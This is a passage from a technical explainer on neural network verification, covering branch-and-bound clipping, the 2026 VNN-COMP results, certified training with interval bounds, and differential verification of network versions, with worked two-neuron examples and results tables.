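A bound that fails over the whole region may still prove the property in part of it. In the worked example, the first pass gave y ≤ x1 + 2. This is at most 2.5 wherever x1 ≤ 0.5, so only inputs with x1 between 0.5 and 1 still need attention. On that strip, h1 and h2 range from −0.5 to 2, and the two upper lines add up to

y ≤ 1.6·x1 + 0.8 ≤ 2.4

This completes the proof in two passes, without splitting on either neuron.

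Zhou and colleagues call this clipping and have added it to α,β-CROWN. The cheap version shrinks the box of inputs, as above. The thorough version, which they call complete clipping, uses the constraints to tighten the bounds of individual neurons inside the network. The table shows what complete clipping did on three groups of properties, with the total time for those that the verifier proved:

| Task | Cases without clipping | Cases with clipping | Time without | Time with |
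|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 7.2 million | 1.5 million | 281 s | 169 s |
| Stability of a drone controller | 142 million | 5.3 million | 115 s | 84 s |
| Database and video-streaming networks | 4.4 million | 2.1 million | 1,581 s | 2,846 s |

Reducing the number of cases doesn't always reduce the running time. On the drone controller, clipping removed 96% of the cases but reduced the time by only about a quarter, because each remaining case took longer. On the database and streaming networks, it halved the number of cases but nearly doubled the time. The version of clipping that needs less computation was faster than no clipping on all three.

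### What NP-completeness means for the number of cases

Deciding whether a ReLU network violates a property is NP-complete. This means that a proposed counterexample is quick to check, and that one can translate any other problem whose solutions are quick to check into a question about a network. One group of test problems in the 2026 competition translates the problem of whether a logical formula can be made true by setting each of its variables to true or false. For a formula with v variables and c clauses, the network has v inputs and one hidden layer of c + 2v ReLUs. The network violates its property exactly when the formula has a solution.

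A verifier that was fast on every network could therefore be used to solve every such formula quickly, along with thousands of scheduling and routing problems. Nobody has found such an algorithm, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. For every known complete verifier, the number of cases can grow exponentially with the number of unstable neurons.

A particular network can need far fewer cases than the worst case. The standard example is ACAS Xu, a family of 45 networks that includes the collision-avoidance network in the first section. Each has 300 ReLUs in six layers, five inputs that describe the positions and speeds of the two aircraft, and five outputs, one for each possible piece of advice. Three hundred ReLUs could have about 10⁹⁰ activation patterns, but the 7.2 million cases in the table above were enough to prove 138 properties, an average of about 52,000 cases each.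 Splitting the inputs instead of the neurons was efficient because there were only five inputs.

Some problems of practical interest are much harder. Zhou and colleagues tried to prove that a neural controller would bring a simulated drone back to a stable position from a wide range of starting states. Without clipping, α,β-CROWN had not finished after three days. With complete clipping, it succeeded in about 22 hours, after checking more than 1.1 billion cases. A complete verifier is guaranteed to finish eventually, but a harder problem of this kind could take too long to be practical.

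### The 2026 competition

VNN-COMP, an annual competition held since 2020, is the best public record of what verifiers can do. In 2026, 13 tools ran on cloud computers of equal cost. Each test problem, called an instance, consists of a network, a property and a time limit. A correct proof or counterexample earns 10 points, a wrong answer loses 150, and "unknown" or running out of time earns nothing. Related instances are grouped into benchmarks, and the organisers rescale the points so that the best tool on each benchmark gets 100, which stops a benchmark with many instances from dominating the result.

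The regular track had 24 benchmarks, so a perfect score would have been 2,400. The leading tools were:

| Tool | Score | Instances settled, of 3,373 |
|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 2,344.0 | 3,164 |
| Vibecheck | 2,278.6 | 3,108 |
| PyRAT | 1,813.6 | 2,679 |
| NeuralSAT | 1,725.5 | 2,637 |
| NNV | 1,149.5 | 1,991 |

α,β-CROWN settled 94% of the instances, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples, and gave one wrong answer. Vibecheck, whose code an AI model wrote, came close behind.

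On ACAS Xu, the top three tools each settled all 186 instances within the limit of 116 seconds per instance. They proved 139 and found counterexamples to the other 47. When researchers first verified these networks in 2017, the times ranged from seconds to days, and some runs never finished.

Larger networks were not always harder:

| Benchmark | Parameters per network | Instances | Settled by α,β-CROWN |
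|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | 1,080 | 1,080 |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 186 | 186 |
| Vision transformers, CIFAR-10 | 68,000–76,000 | 200 | 123 |
| Residual networks, CIFAR-100 | 2.5–3.8 million | 200 | 160 |
| Residual network, TinyImageNet | 3.6 million | 200 | 177 |
| VGG-16, ImageNet | 138 million | 18 | 18 |

VGG-16 is by far the largest network here, but some of its properties allow only a single pixel to change, which leaves few neurons unstable. The vision transformers account for 77 of the 209 instances that α,β-CROWN did not settle. They are much smaller than VGG-16, but every pixel may change and they contain operations that are harder to bound than a ReLU.

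The 94% does not estimate how often a verifier would succeed on a new problem. Almost a third of the instances come from the sentence classifiers, which have a single hidden layer of 128 neurons. Without them the figure is 91%. More importantly, people chose the instances partly so that tools could solve them. A benchmark enters the regular track only if at least half of the participating teams vote for it. The designers of the vision-transformer benchmark cut the networks down to two or three layers because ordinary ones would have been too difficult, and the smaller networks are only about 60% accurate. The winning team proposed seven of the 24 benchmarks, including the vision-transformer one.

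Some designers instead selected for harder instances. For the CIFAR-100 and vision-transformer benchmarks, they removed images that plain CROWN bounds could verify. Another benchmark, built from networks trained to make proofs easier, included instances that α,β-CROWN had failed to settle in 1,000 seconds. α,β-CROWN later settled 38 of the 60. The competition is therefore better suited to comparing tools than to measuring how much of the verification problem researchers have solved.

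The baseline entrant SuperSimple, written by Konstantin Kaulen of RWTH Aachen University, gives a rough idea of what splitting contributes because it never splits. It searches for counterexamples and then computes bounds with adjustable slopes. It found nearly as many counterexamples as α,β-CROWN (1,007 against 1,182) but far fewer proofs (544 against 1,982). On CIFAR-100 it proved nothing, as one would expect after the removal of the easy images. Splitting does not explain the whole difference, since SuperSimple ran without a GPU and settled instances in only 16 of the 24 benchmarks. But it makes sense that the gap is larger for proofs, because a proof has to cover the whole region, while a good search can often find a counterexample directly.

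### How far bounds alone now scale

Branch and bound computes bounds thousands or millions of times, so how much it can verify depends on the speed of each pass. DeepPoly's back-substitution multiplies large tables of coefficients. In a convolutional network, most of the entries are zero and many of the others repeat. Existing implementations work out which entries matter during every run, although this depends mostly on the network's architecture, not on its weights or the region of inputs. Scepter, which Singh and colleagues presented in November 2026, does this analysis once and generates a program for that architecture. The program gives the same bounds as before, apart from rounding, and can be reused for other regions and weights.

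On the networks that both could handle, Scepter ran DeepPoly 5.7 times as fast on average as auto_LiRPA, the library that α,β-CROWN uses for its bounds. It also completed the analysis on two networks that defeated every earlier implementation of DeepPoly in the comparison:

| Network | Neurons | Time per image, DeepPoly | Time per image, intervals |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 (CIFAR-10) | 2.9 million | 190 s | 0.13 s |
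| VGG-16 (ImageNet) | 13.6 million | 909 s | 2.4 s |

The largest network that any of the earlier implementations completed had just under a million neurons.

A completed analysis produces bounds, but whether they prove anything useful depends on how tight they are and how large the region is. The regions here were tiny: each pixel could change by 0.00004 for ResNet50 and 0.000075 for VGG-16, less than a fiftieth of one brightness step in an ordinary digital photograph. Singh and colleagues write that Scepter certifies both networks, but the certificates cover only changes far too small to appear in a stored photograph. The result is an advance in computing bounds but weak evidence that either classifier is robust.

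α,β-CROWN ran out of memory on ResNet50 and out of time on VGG-16 in the same experiments, although it proved all 18 VGG-16 properties in the competition. The two results are compatible because the properties differ. A region in which a few pixels change can be much easier to analyse than one in which all 150,528 input values change slightly.

Scepter's speed is more clearly useful when combined with splitting. Singh and colleagues ran the same input-splitting procedure with Scepter and auto_LiRPA on 80 stability properties of a drone controller, allowing 25 seconds for each. Scepter settled all 80 and auto_LiRPA settled 12. On a second set of 36 safety properties of control systems, with 100 seconds each, Scepter settled 33 and auto_LiRPA 32, even though Scepter was more than three times as fast on the ones that both settled. If every round of splitting doubles the number of cases, a tool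 that is three to five times as fast can complete only about two more rounds in the same time. Whether those rounds settle more properties depends on how close the slower tool was to finishing.

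## Training networks so that proofs succeed

Tighter bounds, splitting and faster code all leave the network unchanged. Training a network to be easier to analyse can make a much larger difference. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (De Palma, 2026) compared two CIFAR-10 image classifiers with the same design, allowing every pixel to change by up to 2/255, or two brightness steps in an ordinary digital photograph. The first came from adversarial training, which repeatedly alters the training images to fool the network and trains it on the altered versions. It classified 73% of the test images correctly even under a strong set of attacks, but a branch-and-bound verifier could certify only 1.2% of the 500 images it tried. The verifier certified 64.4% for the second network, which was trained using interval bounds.

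### Why ordinary training leaves the bounds loose

Intervals ignore how neurons' values depend on each other. Changes that would partly cancel in a real run therefore add up, and the intervals tend to widen from layer to layer. Ordinary training does nothing to prevent this, because its loss depends only on the outputs for the training images themselves.

Suppose a classifier gives class A a fixed score of 3 and gives class B the output y of the two-neuron network. The image at x1 = x2 = 0 belongs to class A. If A leads B by g, the usual loss is ln(1 + e^−g). Now let h1 = x1 + c·x2 and h2 = x1 − c·x2, so that c = 1 is the original network. For x1 and x2 between −1 and 1:

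| c | True maximum of y | Interval maximum of y | Loss on the image | Worst-case loss from intervals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 4 | 0.05 | 1.31 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 3 | 0.05 | 0.69 |
| 0 | 2 | 2 | 0.05 | 0.31 |

The loss on the image is the same in every row, so ordinary training on this image would not reduce c. Training on the last column would push c towards 0, where the intervals are exact. But at c = 0 the network's output would not depend on x2, and accuracy would fall if x2 helps to classify other images.

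### Minimising the worst-case loss

DiffAI, which Mirman and colleagues introduced in 2018, trains on bounds of this kind, using boxes or zonotopes. Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, showed that plain intervals were enough to beat the more sophisticated methods of the time. For each training image, interval bound propagation (IBP) works as follows:

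1. Start with a box of radius ε around the image and pass it through the network.
2. Build a list of worst-case scores from the lower bound for the correct class and the upper bound for every other class.
3. Compute the usual loss on these scores, as if they were the network's real output.
4. Mix it with the loss on the unaltered image and adjust the weights to reduce the total.

The total is

loss = κ · (loss on the image) + (1 − κ) · (loss on the worst-case scores)

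In the example above, κ = 0.5 and c = 1 give 0.5 × 0.05 + 0.5 × 1.31 = 0.68.

Gowal and colleagues found that they had to start with ε = 0, where both losses are the same, and raise it slowly to the target, because training on the full region from the start is unstable. Meanwhile, they lower κ from 1 to 0.5, so the network learns to classify before it has to be provably robust. They also tightened the bounds by subtracting one class's last-layer weights from another's before applying intervals. This keeps some of the cancellation that would be lost by computing a separate interval for each class score.

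Interval bound propagation (IBP) also takes little compute. On a small digit classifier, one pass through the training data took 1.5 seconds with ordinary training, 3.5 with IBP and 8.5 with adversarial training. An earlier method for training provably robust networks took two minutes.

Training with IBP raised the best certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255 from 21.8% to 32.0%. An exact solver certified the 32.0%, but interval bounds alone certified 31.6%, so training had made these crude bounds almost as good as exact ones. At ε = 2/255 the gap was larger, with intervals certifying 44.1% and the solver 50.0%.

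### Why looser bounds train better

Training on tighter bounds usually doesn't work better than training on looser ones, although one might expect it to. In *On the Paradox of Certified Training*, Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues (2021) trained the same digit classifier with five methods. They measured each method's tightness by applying it to an ordinarily trained network, plotting how many images it certified at each region size, and computing the area under the curve. A larger area means tighter bounds.

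| Bounds used in training | Tightness | Certified accuracy at ε = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Intervals | 0.73 | 86.8% |
| hBox, a hybrid of intervals and zonotopes | 1.76 | 83.7% |
| Intervals, with CROWN for the last step | 2.15 | 75.4% |
| DeepZ | 3.00 | 69.8% |
| DeepPoly/CROWN | 3.36 | 70.2% |

The problem with the tighter methods must be that training fails to find the best weights. hBox is provably tighter than intervals, so it can certify any image that intervals can certify on the same network. With perfect training, hBox would do at least as well as intervals.

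Jovanović and colleagues blame two properties of the tighter bounds. The first is discontinuity, which DeepPoly has because its lower line for a ReLU can suddenly switch from a ≥ 0 to a ≥ h. If training adds just 0.01 to h1 and h2 in the original two-neuron network, both lines switch and DeepPoly's lower bound on y drops from 0 to −1.98, while the interval lower bound stays at 0. Training follows gradients, which describe only the slope at the current weights and so don't reflect such a jump.

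The second is sensitivity. DeepZ avoids these jumps, but the slopes of its bands depend on the weights, and the effects compound over the layers. The loss then curves so sharply that its gradient poorly predicts the effect of even a small step.

This explanation fits the results and is widely accepted, but it is hard to test in isolation. When Jovanović and colleagues modified a method to improve one property, another often got worse. De Palma cites later work that smooths the loss so that training can use tight bounds. That work supports the idea that the difficulty comes from the shape of the loss.

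### Mixing attacks with intervals

Pure interval training overestimates the worst-case loss, so it makes the network less accurate in order to reduce a loss that is partly an artefact of the analysis. Adversarial training underestimates the worst-case loss because an attack may miss the worst input. The strongest recent methods are designed to produce an estimate between these two.

MTL-IBP, from 2024, takes a weighted average:

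loss = α · (loss on the interval bounds) + (1 − α) · (loss on the attacked image)

Training on the mixed loss is adversarial training when α = 0 and pure interval training when α = 1. In the two-neuron example with c = 1, an attack that finds the worst input gives a loss of 0.31, and intervals give 1.31. With α = 0.1, the mixed loss is 0.41.

SABR, from 2023, propagates intervals from only a smaller box inside the original region. It runs an attack and places a box of radius τ·ε around the point it finds, shifting the box if necessary to fit inside the region. In the example, with τ = 0.1, the box might span x1 between 0.8 and 1 and x2 between −0.1 and 0.1. Both h1 and h2 are then at most 1.1, so y is at most 2.2 instead of 4, and the loss is 0.37.

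Neither loss is a guaranteed upper bound, since the attack may have missed a worse input elsewhere. The final proofs are still sound, because a separate verifier checks the finished network over the whole region.

The best mixtures can contain very little of the interval loss. In *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026) varied α between 0.0005 and 0.05 in a related method, AD-CERT. Lowering α raised standard accuracy, the share of unaltered images the network classifies correctly. It also raised certified accuracy at first, but lowering α further made certified accuracy collapse.

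### The figures for 2026

The 2026 verification competition included a benchmark built from six networks trained with MTL-IBP. Ladner and colleagues report the results of running α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images per network, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. TinyImageNet is harder than CIFAR-10 because it has 200 classes.

| Images and ε | Network | Standard accuracy | Certified accuracy | Timed out |
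|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Normal | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Normal | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wide | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Normal | 41.21% | 27.81% | 2.36% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Wide | 41.89% | 28.35% | 4.01% |

Of the 60,000 attempts, 2,994 (5%) timed out. The timeouts matter most in the first two rows. The normal network is robust on between 66.0% and 72.6% of the images, and the wide one on between 60.3% and 74.6%, so it is unclear which is more robust.

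Other networks do better in two of the three settings. Each cell gives standard accuracy, then certified accuracy:

| Method | CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | TinyImageNet, 1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition networks, normal width | 83.5% / 66.0% | 57.2% / 35.5% | 41.2% / 27.8% |
| MTL-IBP, retuned | 79.9% / 64.5% | 54.2% / 35.3% | 39.8% / 30.7% |
| AD-CERT | 79.2% / 65.1% | 53.7% / 35.8% | 40.1% / 28.2% |
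| CC-Dist | 81.6% / 64.4% | 55.2% / 35.1% | 43.9% / 27.6% |
| SortNet | 67.7% / 56.9% | 54.8% / 40.4% | 25.7% / 18.2% |

The retuned networks come from *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos, 2026). AD-CERT and De Palma's CC-Dist both train the network partly to imitate an adversarially trained one, which is more accurate but nearly impossible to certify. SortNet replaces ReLUs with a design in which changing every input by at most ε changes each score by at most ε, so the predicted class cannot change if its score leads all others by more than 2ε. SortNet has the highest certified accuracy at ε = 8/255, and De Palma suggests that ReLU networks may have fundamental limitations at that ε.

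Differences of a point or less in this table mean little. Researchers commonly choose settings such as the learning rate and α using test results, and Kaulen and colleagues did the same to keep their figures comparable. When they repeated the CIFAR-10 experiments at 2/255 with a separate validation set, every method did worse. Some of the drop may come from setting aside a fifth of the training data, but the published figures are probably too high.

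Careful tuning also makes recent progress look smaller. Kaulen and colleagues got 35.4% certified accuracy at 8/255 from plain interval training, about the same as from newer methods, although its standard accuracy was only 51.0%. The newer methods are clearly better for small regions. On TinyImageNet, plain interval training reached at most 21.6% certified accuracy, nine points below MTL-IBP.

### The cost in accuracy

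Certified networks make many more mistakes on ordinary images than conventional ones. The competition network for 8/255 misclassifies 43% of unaltered CIFAR-10 photographs, while good conventional classifiers misclassify less than 5%.

Part of that gap comes from the small network and from aiming for robustness at all. De Palma's comparison with adversarial training isolates the cost of being able to prove it, because both networks have the same design:

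| Images and ε | Standard accuracy, adversarial training | Standard accuracy, certified training |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 88.2% | 81.6% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 78.2% | 55.1% |
| ImageNet reduced to 64 × 64 pixels, 1/255 | 40.3% | 28.2% |

At 8/255, the adversarially trained network also did better under attack, classifying 41.6% of the images correctly, compared with 36.8% for the network with certified training. Certified training therefore lowered accuracy by 23 points without making the network harder to fool in practice, though it did guarantee that no stronger attack will succeed on the certified images. The lower accuracy may be acceptable where a single successful attack would be a disaster, but it is hard to justify for most uses of an image classifier.

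Certified training has lowered standard accuracy less since 2018. On the reduced ImageNet, Gowal and colleagues' certified network had 16.0% standard accuracy and 6.1% certified accuracy, while ordinary training gave 51.2% standard accuracy. De Palma's networks average 28.6% standard accuracy and 14.1% certified accuracy.

### Whether intervals impose a limit

Albarghouthi describes the universal approximation theorem, by which ReLU networks can approximate any continuous function as closely as one likes. Jovanović and colleagues cite a stronger result, which Baader and colleagues proved in 2020, that intervals can certify such an approximation. In principle, then, using intervals need not reduce accuracy.

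But simple networks can't always achieve this. One example is any network with one hidden layer of ReLUs that computes |x| for x between −1 and 1, where the true range is [0, 1]. As x increases, each hidden neuron either never falls or never rises, so the width of its interval over [−1, 1] is its width over [−1, 0] plus its width over [0, 1]. The output's width is a weighted sum of these widths, so it adds up the same way. Since |x| changes by 1 on each half, sound bounds must have a width of at least 1 on each, and therefore at least 2 over [−1, 1], where the true width is 1. Adding more neurons to the layer doesn't help, and neither does approximating |x| closely instead of computing it exactly.

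A second hidden layer removes the obstacle:

|x| = 1 − ReLU(1 − ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x))

The two inner ReLUs both have the interval [0, 1], so the outer one receives [−1, 1] and outputs [0, 1]. The final result is [0, 1], which is exact. The same trick works on the two-neuron network. Replacing y = a1 + a2 with

y = 2 − ReLU(2 − a1 − a2)

gives the same output for every input in the region, because a1 + a2 never exceeds 2. But the interval bound shrinks from [0, 4] to [0, 2], the true range.

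The two results are compatible because the approximation theorem guarantees only that some suitable network exists, while the impossibility result rules out networks with a single hidden layer. The looseness of the intervals depends on both the function and how the network computes it.

The approximation theorem is of little practical help because it does not show that training will find such a network or that the network will be small enough to use. The extra ReLU above works because its designer already knew the maximum was 2, and it fixes the bounds for only one region. For x between −0.5 and 0.5, the two-layer network for |x| still gives [0, 1], although the true range is [0, 0.5]. An image classifier needs tight bounds around every image it might receive, and nobody knows in advance what those bounds should be.

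## Proving that two versions of a network agree

A proof about one network may not hold for its next version, because pruning, quantisation and retraining change the weights. Testing both versions on a set of inputs can miss disagreements on other inputs. Differential verification bounds the difference between the two networks' outputs over a whole region of inputs. It uses the old version as the specification, so nobody has to write down what the network should do.

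### Two meanings of agreement

Let f be the old network and g the new one. They are ε-equivalent on a region if no output differs by more than ε:

|g(x) − f(x)| ≤ ε for every x in the region

They are top-1 equivalent if they always predict the same class:

class(g(x)) = class(f(x)) for every x in the region

ε-equivalence and top-1 equivalence do not imply each other. If f gives two classes the scores 5.00 and 4.99 and g gives them 4.99 and 5.00, each score differs by only 0.01 but the predicted class changes. If g doubles every score of f, the predicted class never changes but the outputs can be far apart. ε-equivalence suits networks whose outputs are used as numbers, such as steering angles, while top-1 equivalence suits classifiers.

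Teuber, Kern and Janzen (2025) showed in *Revisiting Differential Verification* that finding a violation of top-1 equivalence between two ReLU networks is NP-complete. Earlier work had shown the same for ε-equivalence, so in the worst case both problems are as hard as verifying a single network.

### Why bounding each network separately fails

Suppose one weight in the two-neuron network changes, so that h1 becomes 0.9·x1 + x2. With x1 and x2 between −1 and 1, interval analysis puts the old output y in [0, 4] and the new output y′ in [0, 3.9]. Subtracting these intervals only shows that y′ − y is between 0 − 4 = −4 and 3.9 − 0 = 3.9, although the two networks are almost identical.

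| Method | Bounds on y′ − y |
|---|---|
| Separate intervals | [−4, 3.9] |
| Separate zonotopes | [−2.05, 2] |
| Tracking the difference | [−0.1, 0.1] |
| Exact range | [−0.1, 0.1] |

Subtracting the two networks' intervals gives a bound that includes cases where the networks receive different inputs. Zonotopes track the variables that neurons share, so they tie both networks to the same x1 and x2. But each network's analysis adds its own noise variables for unstable ReLUs, so the approximation errors for the second neuron don't cancel, even though that neuron is identical in both versions.

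Paulsen, Wang and Wang (2020) demonstrated the problem in *ReluDiff*. They combined two copies of the same network into one that subtracts the copies' outputs, then tried to prove with existing verifiers that the result is always close to zero. DeepPoly could not prove this no matter how long it ran, and ReluVal, which splits the inputs, timed out after several hours. Their own tool, ReluDiff, proved it in less than a second.

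### Carrying the difference from layer to layer

ReluDiff pairs each neuron in the old network with its counterpart in the new one and computes bounds on their difference as well as on their values. Let w and a be a weight and the activation it multiplies in the old network, and w′ and a′ their counterparts in the new one. Then

w′·a′ − w·a = w′·(a′ − a) + (w′ − w)·a

The first term carries forward the difference from earlier layers, and the second adds the difference caused by the change in this weight. In the example, both networks receive the same inputs and only one weight changes, from 1 to 0.9, so the difference between the two versions of h1 is −0.1·x1, which lies in [−0.1, 0.1].

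The next step is the ReLU. Let h and h′ be the inputs to a pair of ReLUs, d = h′ − h their difference, and u and u′ their largest possible values. Each ReLU may be always off, always on or unstable within the region, which gives nine cases for the difference between the two outputs:

| | New ReLU off | New ReLU on | New ReLU unstable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old ReLU off | 0 | h′ | between 0 and u′ |
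| Old ReLU on | −h | d | max(−h, d) |
| Old ReLU unstable | between −u and 0 | min(h′, d) | between 0 and d |

A ReLU never enlarges a difference. If both versions of a neuron are on, it leaves the difference unchanged, and if both are off, it removes the difference. If only one is on, it removes part of the difference. In the example both versions of the first neuron are unstable, so their outputs differ by at most 0.1. The second neuron has not changed and adds nothing. The bound [−0.1, 0.1] is exact, since the difference is −0.1 at x1 = 1, x2 = 0 and 0.1 at x1 = −1, x2 = 1.

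ReluDiff's algorithm as printed would give the looser bound [−0.1, 1.9], because it uses u′ as the upper limit when both neurons are unstable and d can have either sign. A footnote gives the tighter limit, which Paulsen and colleagues had not yet proved when they submitted the paper.

If the bounds are too loose to prove the property, ReluDiff halves the range of one input and tries again on each half. It chooses the input with the largest product of its range and a bound on the difference between the two networks' gradients. A verifier for single networks would choose the input with the most influence on the output. In one of the paper's examples, x1 has the most influence, but the two versions differ mainly in how they use x2, so splitting on x1 would help much less than splitting on x2.

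### Keeping the link to the inputs

When a neuron is unstable, ReluDiff replaces the formula for the difference with two fixed numbers. In the example, it retains the range [−0.1, 0.1] but forgets that the difference depends on x1. Paulsen and Wang (2020), in *NEURODIFF*, keep part of this information by using sloping bounds. If d can range from l to u, with l negative and u positive, the difference after the ReLU lies between

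|l|·(d − u) / (u − l) and u·(d − l) / (u − l)

With d = −0.1·x1, the two bounds are −0.05·x1 − 0.05 and −0.05·x1 + 0.05. The overall range is still [−0.1, 0.1], but the sloping bounds help if the output also includes a third neuron that is always on and whose difference is 0.1·x1. ReluDiff adds the two ranges and gets [−0.2, 0.2]. With the sloping bounds, part of the x1 term cancels, leaving 0.05·x1 ± 0.05, which lies in [−0.1, 0.1].

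NeuroDiff also introduces new variables to represent the difference at some unstable neurons. If later layers add this difference in one place and subtract it in another, the variable cancels, along with the error in its bounds. Each variable takes extra computation, so NeuroDiff limits their number and gives priority to early layers, where errors have the most layers left to grow through.

Paulsen and Wang show the effect on a network with four hidden neurons whose weights they round to whole numbers:

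| Method | Bounds on the difference |
|---|---|
| Bounding each network separately | [−21.83, 21.12] |
| ReluDiff | [−3.11, 2.56] |
| NeuroDiff with sloping bounds only | [−1.97, 1.42] |
| NeuroDiff with sloping bounds and new variables | [−1.65, 1.18] |

VeryDiff, the tool that Teuber and colleagues first described in 2024, applies the same idea to zonotopes. It computes one zonotope for each network and a third for the difference, all sharing the noise variables that describe the input. In the two-neuron example, where x1 = ε₁, the third zonotope is

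y′ − y = −0.05·ε₁ + 0.05·ε_new

This again gives [−0.1, 0.1], and it also shows that the new output cannot be higher than the old one at x1 = 1. When one neuron is off and its counterpart is unstable, VeryDiff reuses the unstable neuron's zonotope, whereas ReluDiff uses two fixed numbers.

DiffPoly, another domain that tracks differences, compares two runs of a single network on different inputs. Teuber and colleagues note that it assumes both runs use the same weights, so it cannot compare a network with its compressed copy.

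### Results for ε-equivalence

Paulsen and colleagues tested ReluDiff on 49 networks whose weights they had cut from 32 bits to 16. They gave each tool up to 30 minutes per property:

| Networks | Properties | Proved by ReluDiff | ReluVal | DeepPoly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 142 | 123 | 69 | 8 |
| Handwritten digits | 600 | 522 | 344 | 314 |
| Human activity from phone sensors | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 |

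On one group of 42 collision-avoidance problems, ReluDiff finished in under a minute, while ReluVal took more than six hours. ReluVal checked over 66 million pieces of the input region, and ReluDiff checked about 66,000. ReluDiff failed on digit images only with the largest network, which has 4,096 hidden neurons, and only when every pixel could change by up to 3 of the 255 brightness steps.

The value of ε matters when judging these results. For ACAS Xu it was 0.05, on scores that range from −0.5 to 0.5, so two networks proved to agree can still differ on each score by up to 5% of that range in either direction. Paulsen and Wang repeated the tests with ε = 0.01. According to their table, NeuroDiff proved 138 of 143 problems and an improved version of ReluDiff proved 91, a gap of 47, though their text gives the gap as 53. On the largest digit network, with 24 randomly chosen pixels free to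 take any value, NeuroDiff proved 99 of 100 properties and the improved ReluDiff proved one.

NeuroDiff's two additions, sloping bounds and new variables, work much better together than separately. When every pixel of the digit images could change by up to 8 steps, a single pass of the improved ReluDiff bounded the output difference at 3.80 on average. Adding sloping bounds alone reduced this to 2.39, adding new variables alone reduced it to 3.77, and adding both reduced it to 1.30.

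VeryDiff's tests involve larger changes, because Teuber and colleagues made the second version by pruning, in some cases followed by more training. The table gives the number of proofs and counterexamples for ε-equivalence:

| Tool | ACAS Xu: proved | Refuted | Digits: proved | Refuted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VeryDiff | 150 | 153 | 352 | 62 |
| α,β-CROWN | 121 | 150 | 175 | 110 |
| Marabou | 110 | 109 | 10 | 24 |
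| NNEquiv | 37 | 142 | 0 | 103 |
| MILPEquiv | 16 | 3 | – | – |

VeryDiff had a median speedup of 15 times over α,β-CROWN on the ACAS Xu problems that both tools solved. In a separate comparison with NeuroDiff, VeryDiff proved 169 properties of the ACAS Xu networks, while NeuroDiff proved 121. On the digit networks, VeryDiff proved 457 and NeuroDiff proved 410.

Much of VeryDiff's gain comes from tracking the difference between the two networks. On the digit networks, it proved about 15 times as many properties with the third zonotope, which tracks this difference, as without it. Tracking helps less with refuting properties, where α,β-CROWN's search for counterexamples did better on the digit networks.

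### Why classification needs a margin

Teuber and colleagues found that the benefit of tight bounds on the difference did not extend to top-1 equivalence, where computing them only slowed VeryDiff down.

The two-neuron network shows why. Suppose class A has a fixed score of 1.5 and class B's score is the network's output. Where the old network predicts B, its output y is at least 1.5. The new output y′ is at least y − 0.1, so it is at least 1.4. Top-1 equivalence requires y′ to be at least 1.5, so the bound on the difference cannot prove equivalence, even though it is exact. If a bound on the difference allows B's score to fall even slightly relative to A's, it cannot rule out a change of class at the decision boundary.

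In this case the property is false. At x1 = 0.76, x2 = 0, the old output is 1.52 and the new one is 1.444, so the prediction changes from B to A. Compression moves decision boundaries, so top-1 equivalence over a large region is usually false.

Teuber and colleagues therefore propose a weaker property, δ-top-1 equivalence. The new network has to predict the same class only where the old network's confidence is at least δ. Confidence here means the probability that softmax assigns to the predicted class. For δ of at least 0.5, that confidence guarantees a lead over every other class of at least

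t = ln(δ / (1 − δ))

In the example, a confidence of 52.5% corresponds to a lead of just over 0.1. The new version can reduce the lead by at most 0.1, and this bound is now enough to prove that the two versions agree wherever the old one is at least 52.5% confident.

VeryDiff tests the lead rather than the confidence itself, so with more than two classes it also requires agreement on some inputs below the chosen confidence. For example, a confidence of 90% implies a lead of at least 2.2 over every other class, but with ten classes, a network can have that lead with a confidence of only 50%. Including these extra inputs can make a true property harder to prove, but it cannot produce a false proof.

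The main test used networks that classify particle jets at CERN's Large Hadron Collider. These networks have to run in real time, so pruned versions are attractive. Teuber and colleagues defined the regions by standard deviations of the inputs instead of small neighbourhoods around known examples, so each proof covers a much larger part of the input space.

VeryDiff proved 77 properties and α,β-CROWN proved 18. On the properties that both proved, VeryDiff's median speedup was 324.5x. The number of proofs is better evidence of VeryDiff's advantage than the speedup, because the median comes from at most 18 properties. The comparison was made before α,β-CROWN added clipping in 2025, so the current gap could be smaller.

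The threshold δ also matters, because a guarantee with a lower threshold covers more inputs. α,β-CROWN gave some guarantee for ten networks. VeryDiff proved agreement at a lower threshold for seven of them and at the same threshold for the other three. For those three, the threshold was 0.9999999, which excludes nearly every input. If the old network never reaches the threshold in the region, the property is worthless because it holds whether or not the two networks agree.

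At a useful threshold, however, the property rules out the confident disagreements that a search near the decision boundary tends to miss. The proof relies on the old network's confidence being meaningful, and a badly calibrated network can be confident on almost every input or almost none.

### Reusing an old proof

A proof of ε-equivalence can extend other proofs about the old version to the new one. If a verifier has shown that the old network scores the correct class more than 2ε above every other class throughout a region, the new network must predict the same class there, because each score changes by at most ε. Where the margin is smaller, the new version needs its own proof, but the verifier may be able to reuse parts of the old one.

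Incremental verification reuses the splits. The earlier proof that y ≤ 2.5 for the two-neuron network ended with three cases, but the verifier first had to try two larger ones that failed. For the new version it can start with the final three:

| Case | Upper bound on y′ |
|---|---|
| h1 ≤ 0 | 2 |
| h1 ≥ 0 and h2 ≥ 0 | 1.9 |
| h1 ≥ 0 and h2 ≤ 0 | 1.9 |

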